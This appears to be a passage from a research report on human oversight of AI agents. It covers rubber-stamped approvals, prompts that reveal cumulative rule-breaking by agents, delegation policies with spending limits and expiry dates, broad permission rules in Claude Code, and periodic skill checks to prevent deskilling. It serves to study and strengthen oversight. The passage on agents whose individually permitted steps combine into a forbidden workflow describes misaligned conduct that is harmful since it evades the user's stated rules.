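Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted an AI's work without much thought. Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said this was a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others had stopped checking after the AI had done well several times, and a few realised only later that they had been careless. One began checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

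Several people stayed busy without evaluating anything. They answered "yes" or "no", told the AI to fix whatever had failed, and looked only at whether the result seemed to work. Similarly, in the experiment, participants did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35.

In 79% of the tasks where people missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them "Are you sure?" would have achieved little. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden fault and missed another, thoroughness ratings averaged almost a point higher for the task where they succeeded. An AI might learn more by asking the owner whether she checked this month's prices as carefully as last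 month's.

A visible failure seemed to restore attention, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one with an obvious failure, participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

If the effect is real, the best time to ask the owner about the AI's role in pricing may be just after she notices a wrong price. But she might overreact and take back work the AI does well, so the AI should show her the error alongside its overall record.

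### Showing what the steps add up to

The most relevant test of a better approval prompt is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which studies requests that look harmless alone but break the user's rule when combined with earlier steps. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

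Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rule. Most of the violations were cumulative, like the invoice file, and the rest were visible in the request itself. Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
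| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, including their original rule. The summary of the combined effect did better than the full log, but the difference could be due to chance. In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people who saw the summary approved 7 of 30, the same as people who saw the log.

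This is encouraging for disclosure at the moment of decision. The owner's AI could say, "In July you asked to approve any new supplier. This order goes to a new one, the fourth since October." But that prompt takes twice as long to answer as a simple approval request, and 12 decisions in 20 minutes can't show whether she would still read it after a year.

### Asking less often, about bigger things

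Approval requests take time and people become habituated to them, which are both reasons to ask rarely. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings. In Vance and colleagues' phone experiment, students were more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings. Standing permission rules can reduce the number of requests, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares them with approving each action.

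Asking for approval only at the end of a job isn't ideal either. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on multi-step tasks. Checks at chosen points during the task cut completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. In a smaller preliminary study, one participant said they would rather do the job alone than check every step.

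A simpler version of their reasoning shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes $c$ seconds, redoing a step takes $s$ seconds, and each step has a small chance $p$ of going wrong. If the user checks every $k$ steps, a mistake means redoing about half of the steps since the last check, so the average time lost per step is

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{p\,s\,k}{2}.$$

The user loses the least time to checking and redoing work if she checks every $k = \sqrt{2c/(ps)}$ steps, where $c$ is the time a check takes, $s$ is the time to redo a step, and $p$ is the chance of a mistake at each step. With a 30-second check, 60 seconds to redo a step and a 2% chance of a mistake, she should check about every seven steps. If mistakes become a hundred times rarer, she should check about every 70.

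The formula assumes that every check finds the mistake. If frequent checks make people less attentive, the best interval between checks is longer than the formula gives. The formula is also designed only to save time, so a very reliable AI following it would hardly ever ask, however dependent its user became. The AI should therefore ask about dependence when its role changes, whatever its error rate.

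Such changes are rare. The owner had three in her first year, compared with 2,000 quotes. They also concern decisions that people tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The owner can decide who should choose suppliers without understanding how the AI places an order.

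A plan for a single job is a weaker substitute. If the AI presents a purchasing plan every Monday, she may approve the fortieth as automatically as she approved the quotes. Each plan could also look reasonable while leaving out that she hasn't spoken to a supplier since the summer. The AI has to notice that its role is growing, even through routine plans, and ask her about it.

Varying the form of a request can slow habituation. In the phone experiment, some students saw warnings that changed in appearance each time. Vance and colleagues estimate that each further warning reduced these students' odds of rejecting a risky app by about 1.2%, compared with 2.7% for those who always saw the same design. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) summarises the benefit as people heeding warnings 20% more of the time. Three weeks is too short to show whether the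 novelty lasts, and changing how a request looks does not clarify its wording.

Approval requests also work better when they don't look like something people always accept. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Their results suggest that people blindly accept dialogs that resemble familiar licence agreements. Button text that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. A disclosure with the owner's recent figures would not look like a licence agreement, and its content would change each time without any design tricks.

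Even a well-designed request can mislead an AI that treats every approval as a considered choice. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so an agent shouldn't take them as evidence that the user wants it to decide alone in future. Before offering to send the owner's emails in April, the AI could have checked how long she kept each draft open. If she approved 200-word emails after two seconds, she may have been too busy to read them.

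## Does it help to set a delegation policy in advance?

With a delegation policy, the owner could decide once, when there is no rush, instead of answering the same question every week. Several philosophers recommend something similar for the self-torturer, a man in a thought experiment who earns $10,000 each time he turns up the electric current running through his body by a step too small to feel.

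### A stopping point chosen at the start

Quinn wants the man to choose a stopping point before the first week. If he chooses setting 300, the money and the pain will compare there much as they did at 299, but he will also have his earlier decision to consider.

He still needs a way to choose the setting, and White borrows one from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Since the man can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, he compares settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300, with its $3 million, to every lower setting in that series, but finds 350 worse than at least one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

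The owner could compare whole arrangements in the same way: a firm where the AI only drafts emails, one where it also sends them, one where it also sets prices, and one where it also chooses suppliers. Each has to be better than all the earlier ones, including January's. She might decide that the third passes and the fourth doesn't, and so stop at pricing, even though by November choosing suppliers looks like one more small step.

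### Why stop when one more step looks better?

When the man reaches 300, almost six years have passed, and 301 still looks better. It isn't obvious why his old decision should outweigh another $10,000.

Quinn argues that a person should still keep to a reasonable plan if the facts turn out as expected. The man knew from the start that 301 would feel like 300, so he has learned nothing that would justify a new plan. Michael Bratman appeals to regret. If the man abandons his plan at 300, he will have no better reason to stop at 301, and he can expect to go all the way to 1000 and wish he had stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the views of David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who assess a person's whole way of making decisions. People who keep to good plans do better than people who reconsider at every step, so on this view keeping to the plan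 is rational even when one more step would benefit them.

Many people find one consequence of that last argument absurd. Suppose a billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but Gauthier and McClennen think you should drink it anyway, because you did well to adopt the plan.

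In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) doubt that the man needs a plan. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. He has more money and feels no worse, so it's hard to say what he did wrong. They also reject Bratman's prediction, because a rational person who passes 25 can still expect to stop well before a plainly unacceptable setting.

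Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary, but a writer who skips work whenever something else is more appealing will never finish. Living without much pain is a similar project. It requires the man to refuse the money at some setting, but permits him to do so at any of many settings. If he goes to 1000, his series of choices is irrational even if no single choice was.

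Staying in touch with her market is a vague project for the owner, because no single call to a supplier matters much, but it does matter if she makes none for two years.

White thinks this account doesn't explain how the man should decide in any particular week. He also thinks that theories based on plans miss something, because a man who ends up at 1000 without ever making a plan has clearly gone wrong, even though he hasn't broken one. White's own test is whether the next step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, provided nothing relevant has since changed in a way the man couldn't have foreseen. An AI could put this test to an owner who never wrote a policy by asking, "If I had proposed in January that I would be running your emails, prices and suppliers by December, would you have agreed?"

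The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that the man can prefer each setting to the one before and still sort settings into categories, such as terrible and fantastic. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) summarises her view that rationality requires him not to end up in a terrible category when a much better one is available, and that he may therefore stop at any fantastic setting even though he would prefer the next. *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (Andreou, 2015) discusses Duncan MacIntosh's opposing view that someone whose preferences really are circular should go to the maximum, because if he stopped any lower he would prefer to be one setting higher.

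Andreou's categories suit the owner well because she can say which outcomes would be unacceptable, such as being unable to quote for a job during a week's outage, even though she probably can't name the best share of work to delegate.

Tenenbaum and Raffman are probably right that going one step past a limit isn't irrational in itself. But the owner has a practical reason to set a limit, because she doesn't notice small losses. An AI can easily check whether an order exceeds $500, but would struggle to judge whether her choices over a year add up to something she would accept. As the objection about settings 25 and 26 suggests, one order over the limit is harmless, so the AI should let her approve it and keep count of how often this happens.

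### Planning without knowing the best point

Budolfson raises a more practical problem. Even if the man tries every setting beforehand, he can't know what it would be like to live for years with a given amount of pain and money. So he can't pick a good stopping point at setting 0, and Budolfson advises him to advance one step at a time until he can tell he has passed the best point, and then stop.

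Budolfson compares this to a game with a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Each day a player stays in, they win $10,000 if the number is higher than the number of days played, and otherwise lose $100. The player should stay in until the first loss. Going too far in this game costs only $100, but the owner could lose much more, because she may not discover until the service fails that she can no longer price a job. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of fading skill, a person who passes the tipping point also keeps drifting towards complete dependence.

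Budolfson's advice therefore works better for emails, where a customer will soon complain about a bad reply, than for choosing suppliers. For suppliers, the owner could set a cautious limit and a date to review it. She doesn't need to guess the best level of delegation in advance, as long as she stops early enough to find out more.

### A policy for the parts firm

Before handing over the choice of suppliers in November, the owner might have written this policy, to start on 1 December:

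| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Work she never delegates | Dropping a long-standing supplier, signing a contract for more than three months, and pricing a new product range |
| Work the AI does with review | It chooses suppliers for existing parts, and she approves the first order from any new one. It sets prices, and she reads ten of the week's quotes every Friday |
| Work the AI does alone | Order confirmations and replies about delivery dates |
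| Limits | $500 per order, $3,000 a week in total, and no more than a quarter of spending with suppliers she has never spoken to |
| Expiry | The AI's authority over suppliers and prices ends on 1 March unless she renews it, after which it only makes suggestions |
| Changes | Stricter terms apply at once. Looser terms apply after 14 days, and the AI shows her the original terms beside the new ones |

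The weekly total is there because a limit per order is easy to get around, even by accident. Ten orders of $450 each stay below $500 and add up to $4,500. The limit on unfamiliar suppliers is the only one that directly concerns dependence. It can stop an order that is perfectly sensible in itself, and the owner can lift the restriction by phoning the supplier, which is what she would need to do to stay in touch with the market. (She could also make a one-minute call just to satisfy the rule.)

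A vague policy is quicker to write but leaves the difficult decisions to the AI. If a user asks it to "keep me involved in anything important", the AI has to decide what is important, and its standard may change as it takes on more work.

### Limits people set for themselves

No trial has tested a policy like this one, but people have set limits on their use of other technology. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. An app stopped when its time ran out, and in most cases people couldn't override this immediately. Changes to a limit took effect the next day.

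Over 12 weeks, the option to set limits reduced use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the effect faded only slightly. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

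The study also tested how habits form. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. They had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. Yet people who knew the payments were coming hardly cut back beforehand, although that would have made the later reduction easier. Their early reduction was about 12% of what Allcott and colleagues would expect from people who fully took habit formation into account.

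So people can understand that a habit will grow and still do nothing about it. The owner might agree that she will get used to the AI choosing suppliers, and then set no limit. Asking her to fill in a number for the limit is therefore likely to help more than explaining how habits work.

The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use at the start of the pandemic, and surveys walked them through choosing limits to match the screen time they wanted. Allcott and colleagues expect that just making limits available would have a smaller effect. Also, many people already think they spend too long on their phones, whereas the owner is pleased with her free Sundays.

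### Getting people to make a rule

Take-up is usually far below 78%. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that restricted access to their own savings, and 28% opened one. After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of the control group. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Philippine smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test. If the offer made no difference to those who declined, about a quarter of those who accepted passed because of it.

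A commitment device can therefore help the people who use it without affecting most people. The phone limits probably attracted more people because they required no deposit and could be changed the next day. A delegation policy should likewise be easy to start and possible to change.

Another way to raise take-up is to require an active choice, where a person must answer but can choose any option. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied an American company that had required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than among later employees, who had to take the initiative to join. This wasn't a randomised trial, but the difference is large. The owner's AI could similarly ask for a spending limit before its first order, with no figure filled in and "no limit" as a permitted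 answer. That would get her to decide, although she might choose "no limit" just to save time.

Planning prompts, which ask people when and how they will do something, have smaller effects. *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) tested them on employees whose company was offering free flu jabs. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated. A prompt to write down a date and time raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points, while a prompt to write down only a date raised it by 1.5 points, which could be chance. So the owner is more likely to review her policy if she puts it in her diary for nine o'clock on 1 March than if she plans to do it in the spring.

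### An assistant that remembers the intention

A policy can't influence a decision if its owner has forgotten it. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) tested an assistant that reminds people what they meant to do. A user types an intention, such as studying, and the assistant asks up to two questions to make it more specific. A language model then compares the screen with the intention every two seconds, and the assistant sends a notification, which the user can dismiss, when the two don't match.

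Over three weeks, 22 people tried this assistant, a simpler program that reminded them of their intention, and a program that only recorded their activity. A language model judged about 10% of activity to be off task with the assistant and 17% with the simple reminders. People's own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions rose from 4.23 to 4.44. A language model both triggered the notifications and judged the results, so people may partly have learned what the software counted as work. Some also found the notifications a burden.

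In interviews before the trial, seven of eight people who had used productivity tools such as website blockers were dissatisfied with them. One had turned off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time. Similarly, if the owner's policy is so rigid that she has to turn it off to place a legitimate order, she may leave it off. She needs to be able to approve a single order without changing the rule.

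The assistant in the trial had to remember an intention for one session of work, but the owner's AI would have to remember one for months. If she wrote in March that she wanted to keep dealing with suppliers herself, the AI could quote this back to her in November and ask whether she had changed her mind. She would then have to decide whether to change the policy. Without the reminder, she might never notice that she was departing from it.

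### How standing rules spread

Standing rules can also remove limits. Claude Code users can write rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command in a programming language such as Python. The second rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs.

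Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about half did. Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules may be sensible, since a programmer who runs Python all day has little to gain from approving it each time. The figures also don't track individual users, so we can't tell from them whether people start with narrow rules and widen them. But broad rules are attractive because they prevent more interruptions. A user asked to approve one Python test can allow only that test or allow all Python.

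These users probably wrote many of their rules in the middle of a job, to get rid of a prompt. The owner would write her policy before the job, when no order is waiting, so she wouldn't be setting a limit just to dismiss a prompt. That doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Imas and colleagues' experiment on waiting, people who planned an hour ahead chose only slightly better than those who didn't.

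Old permissions can also come back. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which software checks the agent's actions, ignores the broadest permission rules but doesn't delete them. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, and by then the user may have long forgotten them.

### Loosening a policy one step at a time

The owner can weaken her policy gradually, just as she handed over her firm. Suppose that each month an order exceeds her limit, initially $500, and she raises the limit by 10%. After a year, the limit is $1,569, more than three times what she first chose, although no single increase was more than about $143. A policy that she can change this easily has the same problem as the self-torturer's dial.

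Delaying amendments weakens one cause of this, present bias, because a looser limit that takes effect only after 14 days won't save her any time today. The delay also gives her time to get over a bad Friday with a supplier. If four orders exceed the limit in the meantime and each takes five minutes to approve, she loses 20 minutes. Making the policy stricter should need no delay, since a mistake in that direction is usually minor and easy to reverse.

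But a delay doesn't stop slow drift. If she waits 14 days for each of the 12 increases, she will still reach $1,569, two weeks later. To prevent that, the AI should compare each proposed limit with the first one. White's exception for unforeseen changes also suggests asking what has happened that she couldn't have expected when she set the limit. A fire at her main supplier's warehouse is a good reason to raise it, but the inconvenience of approving large orders isn't, because she knew about that when she wrote the policy.

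An expiry date can keep a permission granted for a temporary need from becoming permanent. If the owner raises the limit to $1,000 for a busy December, it can return to $500 in January unless she renews the increase. A programmer could likewise let the AI run any Python command only until the project ends. Only the permissions should expire, because if the whole policy lapsed, the AI might lose its limits along with its authority. The drawback is that the owner has to spend time renewing permissions she still wants, and after a few renewals she may stop reading them.

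She could also require a second person's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to make a plan harder to abandon, from promising a friend to save for retirement to having a crew enforce the plan, as Odysseus did. He had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and told them to resist when he tried to get free. The owner's accountant could have a role somewhere between the friend's and the crew's. Because the accountant doesn't gain free Sundays from the AI's work, he or she may be more willing to ask why the limit has doubled.

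This is the most burdensome of the three safeguards. The accountant will charge for his time, may be on holiday when she needs an answer, and will see more of her business than she might like. He may understand her margins but not know whether she can still price a valve. If he approves everything, his review will only delay her. Sending him a copy would be enough for most changes, and she could require his consent only for work she had decided never to delegate.

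Larger organisations can build in a similar safeguard by listing actions that Claude Code's automatic mode should never approve, even at a user's request. To take one of those actions, the user has to leave that mode or run the command personally. This makes the actions hard to take absent-mindedly, but it also blocks them in the rare cases when they are right, so a firm should keep the list short.

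The AI's questions also affect how quickly a policy loosens. If it responds to every order above the limit by offering to raise the limit, it gives the owner a dozen chances a year to weaken her policy, each when she wants something done. It should ask her only to approve the order, and leave any change to the limit for the review in March.

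## Can periodic skill checks keep people able to take work back?

If the owner doesn't renew the AI's authority on 1 March, it will only make suggestions, and she will have to set prices and choose suppliers herself. Her policy depends on her still being able to do this. So do disclosure and pauses, because a list of recent prices is little use to her if she can't judge them, and a weekend to think helps only if she knows what could go wrong. A skill check-in would test whether she still has the ability and give her some practice.

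### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when she has to step in. She will probably have to do so in unusual conditions, when the job is hardest. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested, among other things, letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift.

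The owner is in a similar position. The AI prepares about 2,000 quotes a year and leaves her the unusual ones, such as one for a hotel that wants forty discontinued valves by Thursday. She used to price an unusual job by comparing it with the dozens of ordinary ones she had priced that month, but the AI now prices those.

### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share of examinations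 in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Other changes between the two periods could explain the fall in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients differed too, but one of the differences should have raised the detection rate, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

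Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that two other measures didn't significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop is proportionally about as large as the main result, although it could be due to chance. A better objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

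A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
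| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed reliably from those before it. However, the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five points, and AI hadn't helped them, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

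Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline might therefore disappear once people go back to working alone. That would help an owner who takes pricing back permanently, but it would be less help in a sudden outage. A check-in while the AI still handles everything else would test her under conditions closer to those of an outage.

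### Skills that never form

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already has, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial, connected with Anthropic, in which 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest in debugging, which people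 need when AI code goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer on the task. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz minutes after a task may not predict long-term skill.

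In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without an AI, then removed the AI without warning for the last three. In their first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When the researchers tested everyone beforehand in a second experiment, the gap shrank to six points. It was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

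The same comparison is available from the experiment on feedback about AI use by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, if one leaves out the groups that got feedback or rewards:

| Unaided test | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 50% | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
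| Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, fractions | 62% | 65% |

The gap was smallest in the experiment where the assistant explained the method by default and people knew they would be tested without the assistant. The experiments differ in other ways too, but research in schools fits this pattern. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which an unrestricted AI tutor raised practice grades in mathematics by 48% and lowered exam results by 17%. A version designed to guide students largely avoided the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

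Some studies find no harm. In a trial with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved essays without reliably changing what the students learned. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI made people more productive and had no significant effect on learning. Calculators, an older technology, improved students' mathematical skills, according to two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, cited by Margondai and colleagues. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After they started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, although this study wasn't a randomised trial.

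The owner learned to price long before she had an AI, so most of these results apply more to her staff than to her. A new hire who prices every job with the AI from the first day may never be able to take over from it.

### How fast does an unused skill fade?

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 studies of people who had stopped practising. After more than a year, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had before the break. Mental tasks faded faster than physical ones. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits the trend with a curve on which the loss after time $t$ is

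$$A\,(1-e^{-mt}),$$

where $A$ is the most a person can lose and $m$ sets the speed. On such a curve the loss is fastest at the start, so a first check-in after a month or two would tell the owner more than one after two years. Many of the people in these studies had only recently learned the skill, however, so the owner will probably forget more slowly.

Aviation has the most familiar rules for keeping a skill in use. To carry passengers, an American pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. To fly on instruments, for example in cloud, the pilot must have flown six instrument approaches in the previous six months, and a pilot who goes too long without them must pass a proficiency check. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, after noticing an increase in handling errors.

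Recency rules mostly count practice without measuring its quality, and three landings mainly exercise manual skills, which may be the wrong ones to protect. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which airline pilots' manual skills had survived years of automation fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Similarly, the owner is more likely to lose her ability to spot an odd price than her ability to type up a quote, so a check-in should include some unusual jobs.

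### How often to practise

A randomised trial of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) gives an idea of how much the frequency of practice matters. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) had hospital staff practise briefly at different intervals for a year. By the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. The gap is large, although only 26 people remained in the monthly group and CPR is a more physical skill than pricing.

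Research on memory supports a similar interval. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught more than 1,300 people obscure facts, had them review the facts once, and tested them up to a year later. When the test was a year away, reviewing about three to five weeks after the first session worked best. The owner doesn't know when she will have to take the work back, but a monthly check-in is a sensible starting point.

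Being tested also strengthens memory. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students either read a passage four times or read it once and then try to recall it three times. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but after a week they remembered only 40% of the passage, while the students who had practised recalling it remembered 61%. The owner would therefore get more from pricing a few jobs herself than from reading the AI's prices, even though reading feels easier and covers more jobs.

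### Giving work back on purpose

Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI systems sometimes hand tasks back to people, which could also make practice part of ordinary work. They suggest that experts write down the reasons for their judgments, or list in advance how a decision could go wrong. For junior staff, they propose a system that tracks what each person can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. The AI would at first supply templates or do part of the task, then withdraw help as the person improved.

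Tomašev and colleagues report no test of these proposals. The tutoring experiments give some support to guiding learners instead of answering for them, but they involved maths lessons, and the results may not apply to workplaces. The evidence for written reasons is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues asked people to question an AI's plans in writing, but the results didn't settle whether this helped.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models the main drawback, which is that using a person who is worse than the AI builds skill for later but lowers the quality of today's work. The loss in quality grows as AI improves. The owner can avoid most of it by pricing a job herself and then having the AI check her price before the customer sees it, which takes a few minutes but doesn't lose her the sale.

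The owner of a nine-person firm could also give the practice to an assistant, who would price ten jobs a week with less help each month. The firm would then still have someone who can price jobs when the owner is ill or retires. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of the problems it discusses to fix in principle, because later assessments reveal it and the remedy is to bring back the practice. The firm has no exam board, though, so it would need someone to carry out those assessments.

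### A check-in for the parts firm

The AI's records of a person's work can't replace a skill test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but acquire different levels of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overestimated their later scores without it.

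On the first Friday of each month, the owner might have the AI pick four of the week's quotes, including at least one unusual job, and hide its own prices. She would price them using what she would have during an outage, such as supplier lists and her spreadsheet, and write a sentence explaining each price. The AI would then show her six more quotes, two of them practice copies in which it has planted errors, and she would try to find the errors.

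If a quote takes ten minutes by hand and the second part takes another ten, she spends ten hours a year on these checks. Pricing all 2,000 quotes herself would take about 333 hours. Once a quarter she could also place one order without the AI, phoning two suppliers and comparing her choice with the one it would have made. Replies about delivery dates need no check-in.

She should do the first check before she hands over pricing. Without that baseline, a poor result in November could mean either that she has lost the skill or that the four jobs were hard.

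She also needs to decide in advance what counts as a miss. A good rule is that she has missed if her price would lose money, or if it differs from the AI's by more than 10% and she can't explain why. A large difference alone shouldn't count, because the AI's price may be the one that needs correcting.

Four quotes are a small sample, so a single miss means little. If each quote is an independent test, her chances are:

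| Result | If she still gets 9 in 10 right | If she has slipped to 6 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss in four quotes | 34% | 87% |
| At least two misses | 5% | 52% |
| At least two misses, then at least two again in a second set | 0.3% | 28% |

If two misses counted as failing, an owner who was still good at pricing would have almost an even chance of failing at least once a year. A better rule would be to follow two misses with four more quotes the next week, and to count a failure only if she misses two again. That reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 3% a year, and still catches someone who has slipped to pricing six in ten quotes correctly about 86% of the time within six months. The extra quotes are also useful practice, even if the first result was bad luck.

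If she fails a check, the AI should tell her and ask what she wants to do. She could price ten jobs a week until she passes, train an assistant, or decide that she no longer needs the skill. The AI shouldn't withdraw its help, which would leave her customers waiting while she relearned the job. It also shouldn't use the failure to suggest that she delegate more.

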